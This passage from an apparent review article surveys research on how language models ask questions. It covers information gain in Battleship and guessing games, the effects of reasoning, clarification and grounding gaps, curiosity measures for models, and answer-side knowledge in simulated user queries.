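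Spotters make mistakes, and Grand and colleagues assumed an error rate, ε, of 10% in their calculations. If h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that has probability x of being yes, then

EIG = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

The first term is the Captain's uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the Spotter's errors. With this error rate, even a question that splits the boards in half gains only 0.531 bits. A question that is true of one board in sixteen gains 0.14 bits, compared with 0.34 bits if the Spotter made no errors.

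Three models each played 54 games as Captain, with GPT-5 as Spotter. Llama 4 Scout is a small model and GPT-4o is a larger one. GPT-5, from 2025, is the only one of the three that reasons at length before replying. The targeting score in the table rewards finding ships without wasting shots, and a perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | Expected gain per question (bits) | Questions that gained nothing | Questions per game | Targeting score |
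|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |

GPT-5 asked more informative questions than people, and the other two models asked less informative ones. Much of GPT-4o's deficit came from questions that earlier shots and answers had settled. Without such questions, GPT-4o would average about 0.35 bits of information gain and people about 0.36. The comparison is slightly inexact because each Captain's earlier moves determined the positions it later asked about.

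People and GPT-5 asked several questions early and kept some for later, while Llama 4 Scout tended to use all 15 at the start. Questions about the whole board are useful early, but a Captain who has no questions left after hitting a ship can't ask where the rest of it lies.

### Better questions and better use of the answers

Grand and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of help, none of which involved retraining. In the first, the model proposed up to ten questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected gain. In the second, the program chose the shots, always firing at the tile most likely to contain a ship. The third determined whether to ask or shoot by comparing the best chance of a hit now with the best chance the Captain could expect after an answer. The later chance was discounted slightly, so the Captain asked a question only if it was expected to improve the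 chance of a hit by more than a small margin.

Choosing each question from several candidates raised Llama 4 Scout's average information gain from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, matching GPT-5 without this step, and nearly eliminated redundant questions. The model could evidently write good questions but did not reliably ask them. Rothe and colleagues found roughly the reverse in people, who could recognize good questions but rarely thought of them.

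However, the better questions barely improved Llama 4 Scout's play, raising its targeting score from 0.367 to 0.393. When the model asked its own, weaker questions and the program chose the shots, the score was 0.685. The answers to the model's own questions had therefore contained plenty of useful information, but its shots did not reflect it. Many of its questions thus did poorly on the part of the information-seeking test that concerns how the asker uses the answer.

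With all three kinds of help, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.764. On the same boards, it beat human Captains about 82% of the time, up from 8% without help, and beat unaided GPT-5 67% of the time at about a hundredth of the cost. GPT-5 had little room to improve. Choosing among candidate questions raised its information gain to 94% of the maximum but did not significantly improve its play.

People weren't ideal players either. A program that asks nothing and always fires at the likeliest tile scores 0.614, almost exactly the same as people who asked eight questions a game. But pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, so the answers probably made up in part for people's inability to keep track of a billion possible boards.

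The methods also worked in a version of the board game Guess Who?, where the player has eight questions to identify one of 100 characters by features such as hats and hair colour. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 30% to 72%.

### Does reasoning help?

GPT-5 differs from the other Captains in more than reasoning ability, so its results can't show how much reasoning contributes. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) compared similar models with and without reasoning. A model had up to thirty yes-or-no questions to identify one of the world's forty most populous cities, starting with 5.32 bits of uncertainty. A second model answered, and a third crossed off the cities that each answer excluded. In some games the asker could see which cities remained, and in others it had only the conversation.

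The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, both found the city every time when they could see the list. Reasoning shortened the average game only from 8.0 questions to 7.1. Without the list, the non-reasoning version won 10% of its games and the reasoning version won 93%. Turning on reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B raised its win rate from 8% to 94% and its average information gain per question from 0.17 to 0.41 bits. Reasoning seems to help most when the model has to keep track of the possibilities itself. It isn't always necessary, though, since Llama 3.1 8B won 81% of its games without a list or explicit reasoning.

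Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B asked questions that gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, equivalent to narrowing the forty cities to between one and two, yet it hardly ever named the right one. It hadn't seen the list of cities, so it may still have been considering others. But Llama 3.1 8B hadn't seen the list either, which suggests that Qwen3-8B often failed to draw the conclusion supported by the answers it received.

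Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models considered but did not ask. Without the list, Qwen3-8B considered nearly ten questions per turn and picked the most informative one 19% of the time. That figure makes its choices look worse than they were, because the researchers scored each question by the information it would have gained given the actual target, which the model did not know. In games with the list, the best candidates from Qwen3-30B averaged 1.40 bits. A yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, so some of those "best" questions must have been lucky guesses.

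### Questions that need more than yes or no

In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), the guesser had to identify everyday objects, 858 in all, without a list of candidates. It could ask any question except one that requested the answer directly, such as "What is the object?" Llama 3.3 70B found 39.4% of the objects within fifty turns. Only 5.9% of its questions were open-ended, although "What material is the object made of?" is informative whatever the answer, while a no to "Is it metal?" may reveal very little. The model also asked near-identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany.

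A rule against asking the same type of question twice in a row raised its success rate to 80.0%. A rule requiring open-ended questions, except for final guesses, raised it to 97.4%, and raised GPT-4o's from 64.1% to 98.5%. The models could ask open-ended questions and use the answers, but seldom did so by default. When researchers have them write questions about a passage, by contrast, the models favour questions that need long answers. They may have defaulted to yes-or-no questions here because the set-up resembles Twenty Questions, which people traditionally play that way.

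Hutson and colleagues could not calculate entropy in the usual way because they had no fixed set of objects. In their main measure, a separate model lists the properties that each answer suggests, such as being metal, and scores each one. These scored properties form a set of beliefs, and a question's gain is how much its answer changes them. Games in which this gain was one standard deviation higher were 43% shorter. The measure helps predict success, but it reflects the scoring model's beliefs and cannot show what the guesser was unsure about.

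For comparison, the researchers had four people play the game. Two were members of the research team, who found 96.3% of the objects and averaged 7.0 questions in the games they won. The other two were volunteers new to the task, who found 88.8% and averaged 9.2 questions in the games they won. Four players are too few to establish how people in general would do, and two of them had helped design the test.

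### Knowing what is missing and when to stop

Players of a guessing game know that they lack information, but *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge for themselves how much they lack. It used 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, most with a known number of missing facts. In one example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and the solver may need to know whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

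They recorded separately whether a model had gathered enough facts to determine the answer and whether its answer was right. The distinction matters because models often guess correctly. On an existing medical test, one mid-sized model was right in roughly 60–70% of cases before asking any questions.

The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were good at detecting incomplete logic problems, classifying only 0.6% of them as complete. But when two facts were missing, the models underestimated how many were missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right set of facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% of problems with three. Telling the models the number of missing facts helped only modestly. When they could ask for facts one at a time, they often stopped before they had enough.

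A poor first question usually did little harm if the second was good. In these conversations, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information almost as often as in those that began well, with a gap of at most five percentage points. The comparison leaves out conversations in which the second question was also poor, so it shows that models can recover but not that they usually do.

The order of questions also mattered in the medical problems. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models that asked questions out of order gave fewer correct diagnoses and recommendations, even when they eventually collected every necessary fact.

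Huang and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions. The models narrowed the possibilities quickly at first, then struggled to separate the closely related ones that remained. Some models asked similarly informative questions but differed substantially in how often they identified the secret. To see why, the researchers gave several models the same finished dialogues and had each name the secret. Stronger models did so more reliably, so some of the failures came from how models used the answers, not from their questions.

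Newer models seem to make this mistake less often. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had six of them play 68 games each. The questioner received between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, one of which was the target. It had just enough yes-or-no questions to find the target if each answer halved the remaining candidates. A second copy of the same model saw only the target and answered the questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 won the most games (82%), and Claude Opus 5 won the fewest (41%).

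Only 2–4% of these questioners' losses came from naming a paragraph that the answers had ruled out. Most of the others were split fairly evenly between wrong answers to the model's questions and questions that failed to separate the target from the paragraph the model named. Both problems are hard to recover from, because the game has no spare questions and the questioner isn't told when an answer is wrong. Among the five best models, each extra round multiplied the chance of winning by about 0.93.

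Claude Opus 5's first questions received a yes only 22% of the time, which corresponds to 0.76 bits per question. The questions may have been less narrow than this implies, because the answering copy sometimes said no when it should have said yes. Of the 34 answer errors on which three judges agreed, 32 were of this kind.

### Too efficient to be human

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 received a yes to 49% of their first questions in Potash's games, so they gained almost exactly one bit of information per first question. They did this partly by dividing the titles alphabetically or by some similar ordering, as 26% of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions and 22% of Kimi K3's did in games with 64 or more paragraphs. GPT-5.6 Sol opened one game by asking whether the subject's name began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. The rules allowed this, and it is an excellent way to find one paragraph among 1,024, but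 someone curious about the subject would learn almost nothing about it from the answer.

The Battleship results show the same gap between efficient and human questions. GPT-5's questions gained 0.119 bits more than people's, while Llama 4 Scout's gained 0.109 bits less and GPT-4o's 0.055 bits less. By this measure, GPT-5, the best player of the three, was the least like a human Captain, though only by a narrow margin. Training a user simulator to maximise information gain would therefore make it more humanlike at first and then less so. The right target is the gain from the question a person would ask in the same situation.

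Questions with nearly the same information gain can also differ in how human they seem. A program choosing among GPT-4o's candidate questions selected one that asked whether any part of a ship lay on D1, D2, D3, E7 or H1, which was worth 0.51 bits. A human Captain got 0.52 bits from "Is orange vert?" Few people would think of asking about those five scattered tiles, and the question is hard to turn into a picture of where the ships might be. The model in *Question Asking as Program Generation* would penalize its complexity.

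People in Grand and colleagues' study also relied on their partners to understand them. About 23% of their questions depended on something said earlier and 22% on earlier states of the board, and some contained vague words such as "near". One Captain asked "Is red close to green?" and a Spotter answered no, though the researchers who later checked the board all thought the answer was yes. Captains also joked and complained in their questions. One put "trigger happy lol" before a question about four tiles, and another began with "you lied...." after an answer had led to a long run of misses. These remarks add no information about the board, but a realistic simulator would include them.

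People also ask questions that aren't expected to reduce their uncertainty. In a game called GuessWhat, one player tries to identify the object in a photograph that a partner has in mind. Testoni, Bernardi and Ruggeri (2023), in *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task*, analysed the successful games in a collection of 155,000 dialogues. Players did better than random questioning but worse than the best possible strategy. At some points they asked questions with no expected information gain, even though they paid a small fee for each one. Testoni and colleagues think these questions served a practical purpose in the conversation. A player had only one guess, so paying to confirm a belief before acting on it could make sense.

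Redundant questions are therefore not a fault in themselves. Llama 4 Scout's were a fault partly because it asked them at more than six times the human rate in the same game. A simulator would also have to ask them when people do, for example just before a decision they can't take back.

### What a list of possible answers leaves out

All of these measurements require someone to specify the possible answers, or at least what kind of thing the secret is. *Searching large hypothesis spaces by asking questions* notes that most mathematical studies of human questions gave participants a small, explicit set of possibilities, whereas the sets people face in life are often unbounded. It therefore uses a large collection of objects and questions to estimate expected information gain in an unrestricted game of Twenty Questions. The set of possibilities is much larger in this game, but the player is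 still looking for a single object.

Someone who asks why their bread did not rise may not have a fixed set of possible answers in mind. They may have thought only of old yeast and a cold kitchen, when the cause was too much salt. An entropy calculated over those two causes gives the real one a probability of zero, so the formula cannot measure the value of finding it. The answer may also leave them with more to wonder about than before, such as how salt affects yeast and whether it explains last week's loaf. With a fixed set of possibilities, a question can never be expected to increase uncertainty, so the calculation leaves out diversive curiosity, which opens new gaps in knowledge.

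A measure in bits also doesn't account for how useful information is. Learning whether a platform is for uptown trains can provide exactly one bit, and so can learning how a stranger's coin landed. A scientist can add a score for usefulness, as Rothe and colleagues did with mistakes prevented, but must first decide what the asker is trying to achieve. In most conversations, a simulator has to get that goal right too.

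The games' instructions supply that purpose by telling the player that something is hidden and that questions will help find it. In Loewenstein's theory, curiosity starts when someone notices a gap in their knowledge, but a model can be an excellent Captain without identifying such a gap on its own.

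## How often do models ask out of apparent curiosity, and can it be measured?

Outside guessing games, researchers seldom have the list of possible answers they would need to calculate how useful a question is. Instead, they rate questions that a model writes on request, give it the questionnaires and tasks that psychologists use on people, or classify the questions it asks real users. Most of these studies don't ask the model to play a human, though some prompts tell it to be curious.

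### Rating questions written on request

Javaji and Zhu (2024), in *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?*, gave eight language models short statements and told them to imagine being a person encountering each one for the first time, with no prior knowledge, and to write the first five questions that came to mind. Of the 1,988 statements, 1,101 were true statements from physics, chemistry and mathematics, and 300 concerned everyday life. The other 587 were deliberately false, such as "The sum of 5 and 6 is 55."

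Three language models scored each set of questions from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly the questions address the statement), coherence (whether they form a logical line of inquiry) and diversity (how many aspects they cover). A fourth model combined the scores. GPT-4 and Mistral 8x7B came first in most categories, but Phi-2, a Microsoft model with only 2.7 billion parameters, often did about as well. Javaji and Zhu conclude from this that size alone does not determine a model's potential to acquire knowledge.

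The scores reflect real differences in the questions. When GPT-4 deliberately made some questions worse, relevance scores fell from 4.8 to as low as 1.0. Four graduate students rated about 1,000 items, and Cohen's kappa for their agreement with the combined scores ranged from 0.55 for diversity to 0.66 for relevance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

However, a teacher who knows Pythagoras's theorem thoroughly could write five relevant, coherent and varied questions about it, and would probably outscore a beginner. The definition of coherence favours the teacher because it rewards a sequence that would advance a beginner's understanding, and planning one requires knowing what comes later in the subject. A beginner's second question usually depends on the answer to the first, but these models wrote all five at once and never received an answer. People who really want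 an answer can also score badly. Kiesel and colleagues' judges, for example, rejected 40% of human follow-up questions as invalid.

The false statements look like a better test, because they contain an error to notice. Mistral 8x7B, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model questioned the truth of about 250 of them, while GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama model questioned 100 to 150. But it is unclear what a good score would be, because the prompt told the models to have no prior knowledge, and someone who could not add would have no reason to doubt that 5 and 6 make 55. A model that questions this statement has detected the error, but only by using knowledge it was told not to have. Some of the questions may also be routine. Javaji and Zhu's example is "Are there any exceptions to this rule?", which could also be asked about a true rule.

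### Asking a model how curious it is

Psychologists often measure people's curiosity by asking them about it. In the revised Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale, people rate how well 24 statements describe them, from 1 to 7. The scale has six facets rather than five because it splits social curiosity in two. Each facet has four statements. According to GESIS's *Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)*, researchers have validated the scale on samples of several hundred people in the United States and Britain.

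Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did Apple Fall*, gave the statements to nine models and compared the results with published human scores.

| Facet | What it covers | People's average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyous exploration | Enthusiasm for learning new things | 5.03 | 5.03–7.00 |
| Deprivation sensitivity | Frustration at an unsolved problem | 4.54 | 4.75–6.23 |
| Stress tolerance | Coping with the anxiety that new things bring | 5.36 | 3.45–4.40 |
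| Thrill seeking | Taking risks for new experiences | 4.93 | 1.58–4.71 |
| Overt social curiosity | Asking about other people | 4.86 | 4.60–6.25 |
| Covert social curiosity | Quiet interest in other people | 4.16 | 2.90–5.53 |

The models generally described themselves as more eager for knowledge than people are, and less willing to face stress or risk. But many of their answers were unreliable. McDonald's omega, which estimates how far the answers within a facet vary together, was at least 0.80 on every facet for people but never above 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek V3.1 had a perfect 1.00 on joyous exploration, but that value is meaningless because the model gave those statements the top mark every time, so its answers didn't vary.

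Scores also depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B rated itself very differently when asked to answer as "a curious student" than as a human without emotions, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it has no fixed trait of curiosity. A person told to play a part would change their answers too, so the shift doesn't by itself show that the model lacks such a trait. But it makes the ordinary scores hard to interpret, since a model's default manner is also a product of training.

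Their other evidence uses a technique called the logit lens, which shows what answer a network would give if it stopped at an intermediate layer. High curiosity scores appeared only in the last four layers, and they take this to mean that curiosity does not drive the computation. This is weak evidence unless the model's answers to unrelated questions become readable much earlier.

### Behavioural tasks

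Wang and colleagues also adapted three tasks that psychologists designed for people. In the first, the model guesses a nine-letter word with some letters missing and may then ask to see the answer. *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, reports that models asked in 70–80% of cases and people in 37.8%. The two figures are hard to compare. The published paper describes seeing the answer as free, but the prompt in its appendix warns that it costs part of a bonus, which a model cannot spend. The task also records only the request, so it can't show whether seeing the answer changed what the model did next.

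The second task puts the model in a submarine with two windows, where it knows more about which fish is behind one window than the other. Every model chose the less certain window less often than people did, which Wang and colleagues class as low thrill seeking, consistent with safety training. But the psychologists who devised the game used it to study scientific curiosity in children. If six kinds of fish are equally likely behind a window, opening it has an expected information gain of about 2.6 bits, while opening a window with a known fish has none. So models sought information more than people in the word game but less than people in the submarine, a conflict that the label "thrill seeking" obscures.

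In the third task, the model chatted for ten rounds with a stranger, played by another model, and then guessed the stranger's personality type. The researchers counted the model's questions about the stranger's personal life, but only in conversations that ended in a correct guess. A model that asks few questions will seldom guess correctly, so this rule probably excluded some of the least inquisitive conversations.

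In both self-reports and behaviour, models generally score high on wanting answers and low on choosing uncertainty. The two measures agree less well for individual models. DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3 8B rated their overt social curiosity above the human average but asked the stranger slightly fewer questions than people do. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave itself the lowest rating for covert social curiosity but asked more questions than people do.

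The two versions of the paper report the same questionnaire scores but reach nearly opposite conclusions. The 2025 version concludes that models are generally more curious than people, while the published version concludes that their answers and choices resemble curiosity but don't reflect an intrinsic trait. The published version's conclusion fits the evidence better because the self-reports are so unreliable.

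Wang and colleagues also tested whether imitating curiosity makes a model better at solving problems. They told models to act as a "smart and curious student" who asks and answers questions while reasoning. On a test of finding clues in long stories, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 42.8% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt to 45.2%, but used about twice as much text. Qwen2.5-7B gained more from being trained on this kind of reasoning, scoring 64.0% compared with 54.5% after training on ordinary reasoning. The model answers all of these questions itself, so they may organise its thinking but don't obtain information from anyone else.

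### Sorting the questions models ask real users

A model's questions to real users are better evidence of what it does by default. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah and colleagues collected assistants' questions from four public sets of conversations. Models wrote the assistant's replies in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. In OASST1, people wrote both sides of the conversation, so it shows how people ask questions when they play the assistant.

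A program first picked out sentences that looked like questions. GPT-5 mini then discarded any that did not address the user, such as quiz items and lines of dialogue in a story, and sorted the rest. Curiosity-oriented questions ask for missing knowledge, a cause or further possibilities, or invite the user to examine their own reasoning, consider someone else's view or imagine different conditions. Other questions ask for details the task requires, clear up an ambiguity, settle matters such as format, or keep the conversation going. The taxonomy has separate labels for intrusive questions about private matters and for questions that steer the user.

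| Conversations | Candidate questions | Real questions to the user | Curiosity-oriented | Share of candidates | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| OASST1 (replies by people) | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 16.8% | 21.2% |

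Borah and colleagues report that 17–28% of all questions were curiosity-oriented, but their counts give 17–26% of the candidate questions, or 21–39% of the real questions. The 21–39% range is more informative because it excludes quiz items, which the model didn't ask anyone. By either calculation, most questions served some other purpose.

These figures are shares of questions, so they can't show how often models ask out of apparent curiosity. A model that asked one question in a thousand replies would score 100% if that question seemed curious. The figures also don't show that models are less curious than people. The people who wrote OASST1's replies fall within the models' range, at 28.1%, which suggests that the assistant's role may explain much of the shortage of curious questions. However, they were imitating an assistant and may have had different topics to discuss.

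Three people checked 260 of the labels and agreed with GPT-5 mini 92% of the time on whether a question was curiosity-oriented. On the 20 questions that all three labelled, they agreed with one another 80% of the time. The distinction can be hard to draw. For example, "How, then, did redness come to exist?" is one of the published examples of curiosity, but it reads more like a step in an explanation than a question for the user. An OASST1 assistant wrote it after a request to simplify an explanation of consciousness.

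The share of questions that were curiosity-oriented varied with the subject. In WildChat, it was 69.5% after a user had presented an argument or a piece of reasoning. It also varied between models, from 54% for GPT-4 to 20% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, though these models, all now old, served different users with different requests.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model asks questions. Borah and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 80 messages for which a curious question seemed suitable. It included one in 1.2% of replies when told to answer directly, 52.5% when told to ask if necessary, and 83.8% when encouraged to be curious. A low rate in chat logs may therefore reflect how developers have set up a model more than its ability to ask such questions.

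### Conversation-keeping questions and real gaps

Among the WildChat questions that were not curiosity-oriented, those that keep a conversation going were one of the largest groups. The reply to "Would you like me to continue?" determines what the model does next, but the same words could end almost any message, so their content depends very little on what the model has failed to understand in this one. Jung and colleagues found the same kind of stock phrase at the end of long answers to Reddit posts.

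The curiosity-oriented group also excludes requests for clarification, although many of them, such as "What do you mean by 'better' here?", clearly seek information. The taxonomy classifies questions by what they invite the user to think about, so a high score does not necessarily indicate much interest in the answer.

### What users write next

To test whether a model's curiosity-oriented questions affect what the user says next, Borah and colleagues paired each one with a question of another kind from the same model family and on the same broad topic. They chose the closest match on features such as the length of the user's previous message. They then used GPT-5 mini to judge whether the user's next message expressed curiosity.

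It did so more often after curiosity-oriented questions, by 12.1 percentage points in WildChat, 9.5 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 13.7 in ShareGPT. In OASST1, where people had written the questions, the difference was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. The share of users who asked any question of their own did not rise consistently. It rose by 2.0 points in WildChat and fell by 3.5 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

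These are associations, and the matched pairs were not very similar. In WildChat, replies with curiosity-oriented questions were 0.81 standard deviations longer even after matching. Borah and colleagues adjusted for such differences in a further analysis, but they could not adjust for interest that didn't show in the log. A user already absorbed in a subject may prompt the model to ask a curious question, then write another curious message regardless of that question. Consistent with this, the estimates were largest for users whose previous message already contained the most signs of reasoning and inquiry.

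Borah and colleagues also followed some conversations for five turns, using a different judge and a looser definition of curiosity. Users who had received a curious question showed slightly less curiosity than others for three turns and slightly more by the fifth. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero, so chance explains the pattern as well as the delayed effect they suggest.

They then asked 50 people to compare a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question as replies to the same message. Participants usually preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to continue. They were most open to questions when the message asked for advice or help with creative work or research. The direct answer always came first on the page. Participants were also judging other people's problems,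 so their preferences may differ when the problem is their own.

### Why assistants seldom check what people mean

People in conversation continually check that they understand each other, building the shared understanding that linguists call common ground. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do this too. The study used 300 conversations in which one person was teaching English, offering emotional support or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own next message.

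GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human messages to contain a request for clarification, a follow-up question or a bare acknowledgement such as "I see". In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, something like a president. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and remarked on the responsibility.

In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did, in 11.6% of messages compared with 12.0%. But it seldom asked them at the same points as the teachers (Cohen's kappa was only 0.17).

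Shaikh and colleagues suspected that training was responsible, because developers train assistants to carry out instructions directly. They compared two versions of the open model Mistral on the emotional support conversations. One had been trained to imitate good replies, and the other had also received preference training, which uses pairs of replies to teach a model to produce the kind that people or other models prefer.

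| Share of messages containing | People | Imitation only | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Request for clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |

After preference training, the model generated fewer follow-up questions and more signals of understanding. The drop in questions is modest and the margins of error overlap, so this comparison alone does not prove that preference training suppresses questions. Such an effect is plausible, though, because someone comparing two single replies sees that a question has delayed the answer but doesn't see the better answer it might have led to.

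Telling a model to ask more questions only partly solved the problem. A prompt designed to encourage grounding raised the share of GPT-3.5's messages with follow-up questions from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate, but its agreement with people on when to ask them reached only 0.26.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) later found similar gaps in real chat logs. Models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of this kind also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

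Newer models still ask less than their tasks require. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely asked what the user meant when asked to answer them. This suggests that they have more trouble acting on ambiguity than detecting it. Claude models asked most often. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which tests vague programming requests, nearly all models asked fewer questions than human annotators considered necessary. Reasoning before replying did not help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with it than without. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but many of its questions missed the main ambiguities.

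Models now differ greatly in how readily they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that, on long agentic tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's questions were also more specific, such as whether to use first-quarter figures for the financial or the calendar year. Yet it completed only 3% of sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in many other ways, so asking may not be the cause, but the number of questions is clearly a poor guide to how well a model gets and uses the information it needs.

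*Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that people who have answered a model's clarifying questions may feel better understood and check its next answer less carefully, even if that answer is wrong.

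## Can a model that knows the answer ask like someone who does not?

A model that plays a user can often answer the questions it writes, so it has to write them as if it didn't know the answers.

People also find it hard to set aside what they know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named this difficulty in their 1989 paper, *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. Their experiments contradicted economists' assumption that well-informed people can reproduce the judgements of less-informed ones. Participants could not ignore their private information even when doing so was in their interest. Market forces halved the effect. In a well-known demonstration at Stanford, people tapped out a familiar song with a finger and guessed how often a listener would name it. They expected about 50%, but listeners managed 3%, because only the tappers could hear the tune in their heads.

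Because of the curse of knowledge, a model that can't set aside what it knows when simulating a curious person will include part of the answer in its question.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in simulated pupils and call it the competence paradox. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it learned in training, so its mistakes may look like an expert's answer with errors added. They want developers to specify in advance what a simulated learner can draw on, which misconceptions produce its errors and how teaching changes both. Starting from a base model does not avoid the problem, since *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them.

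### Tracing a query's concepts to their source

Web search is a good setting for measuring the problem because people type their first query before seeing any results. Ma and colleagues, whose study supplied the mad cow example, used UQV100, a collection of 100 search topics, each with a backstory. It includes 10,835 queries written by 263 crowd workers who had read only the backstories.

The researchers had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek write about 20 queries per topic with each of five prompts, and analysed the resulting 77,004 queries. Three prompts gave the models only the backstory. One of these was plain, one told the model to write as a subject expert, and one told it to avoid concepts that the backstory did not support. The other two included text or key terms from relevant documents, to check that the method would detect the extra knowledge.

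Software then extracted the concepts from each query, such as names, phrases and content words, and put each concept in the first of these categories that fitted:

1. The concept appears in the backstory.
2. At least 10% of the workers on that topic used it.
3. At least one worker used it.
4. It is too generic to be informative.
5. It is prominent in documents that human assessors had judged relevant to the topic.
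6. It fits none of the above.

The fifth category contains the candidates for answer-side knowledge, which a real asker would have only after getting the answer. Because of the order, the software treats an odd technical term as something a person might say if even one worker typed it, however prominent the term is in the documents.

The intrusion rate of a query is the share of its concepts that fall in the fifth category, leaving out the generic ones:

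intrusion rate = candidate answer-side concepts ÷ all non-generic concepts

The mad cow query, "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the software finds six concepts in it. "Guidance" isn't counted because it is generic. "Symptoms" comes from the backstory, and we can assume "NHS" fits no category. The other three, prion disease and the two forms of Creutzfeldt-Jakob, are candidates, so the intrusion rate is three of the five counted concepts, or 60%. The human query "mad cow disease symptoms in humans" scores zero because every concept in it comes from the backstory.

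A model can lower this rate without removing anything. If the query also mentioned five things from the backstory, such as the friend and the trip, the rate would fall to 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, with the same three medical terms still in place. Ma and colleagues therefore also counted how many queries contained at least one candidate. These are the results for the prompts that contained only the backstory:

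| Prompt | Intrusion rate | Queries with at least one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| Write as an expert | 5.60% | 41.5% |
| Avoid unsupported concepts | 6.28% | 20.7% |

The expert prompt has the lowest rate of candidates but the most queries containing one, because its queries were nearly 50% longer. The instruction to avoid unsupported concepts helped more than the rates show, but one query in five still contained a candidate. Across all five prompts, candidates made up 7.40% of non-generic concepts and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. The 7.40% figure includes the two prompts that showed the model document text, so the rates in the table are better estimates for an ordinary simulation.

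The model and the prompt made little difference to the average rate, each explaining less than 1% of the variation. The topic explained about 67%, with rates from zero to 17.2%, presumably because some subjects have a specialist vocabulary that models know and the public doesn't. A newer model didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 wrote only 62.6% of its queries without any candidate, compared with 71.9% for GPT-4.1.

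### How much of this would a real user not have known?

Because software can check only whether workers used a term, not whether they knew it, Ma and colleagues had three people judge 220 of the candidates from the backstory, query and concept alone. The judges decided that 45.5% of the candidates would require research, below the 50% minimum the researchers had set before the study. Precision rises to 68.2% under the relaxed criterion, which also counts concepts that someone might know from personal experience. Most of the remaining candidates were common knowledge, and 9.5% were in the backstory, usually with the words arranged differently.

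Ma and colleagues count the familiar concepts as a second kind of intrusion, since even users who know such a term are unlikely to put it in a first query. This is a reasonable complaint about realism, but it concerns word choice rather than knowledge. Under the stricter definition of answer-side knowledge, only the 45.5% clearly qualify. If that share held for the plain prompt, the intrusion rate would be about 3% instead of 6.84%. This estimate is rough and omits any answer-side concepts that the software missed.

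A concept counts as prominent if it is among the top 200 terms in the relevant documents. Reducing the cut-off to the top ten lowers the rate from 6.2% to 1.9%, although the prompts stay in roughly the same order.

The study also can't show that models use answer-side concepts more often than people do, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that it does. By definition, the fifth category excludes any concept that a worker used, so the human queries automatically score zero. A fairer comparison would set some workers aside and score their queries against everyone else's. Some of their terms would probably be unique to them and prominent in the documents, which would give people a rate above zero.

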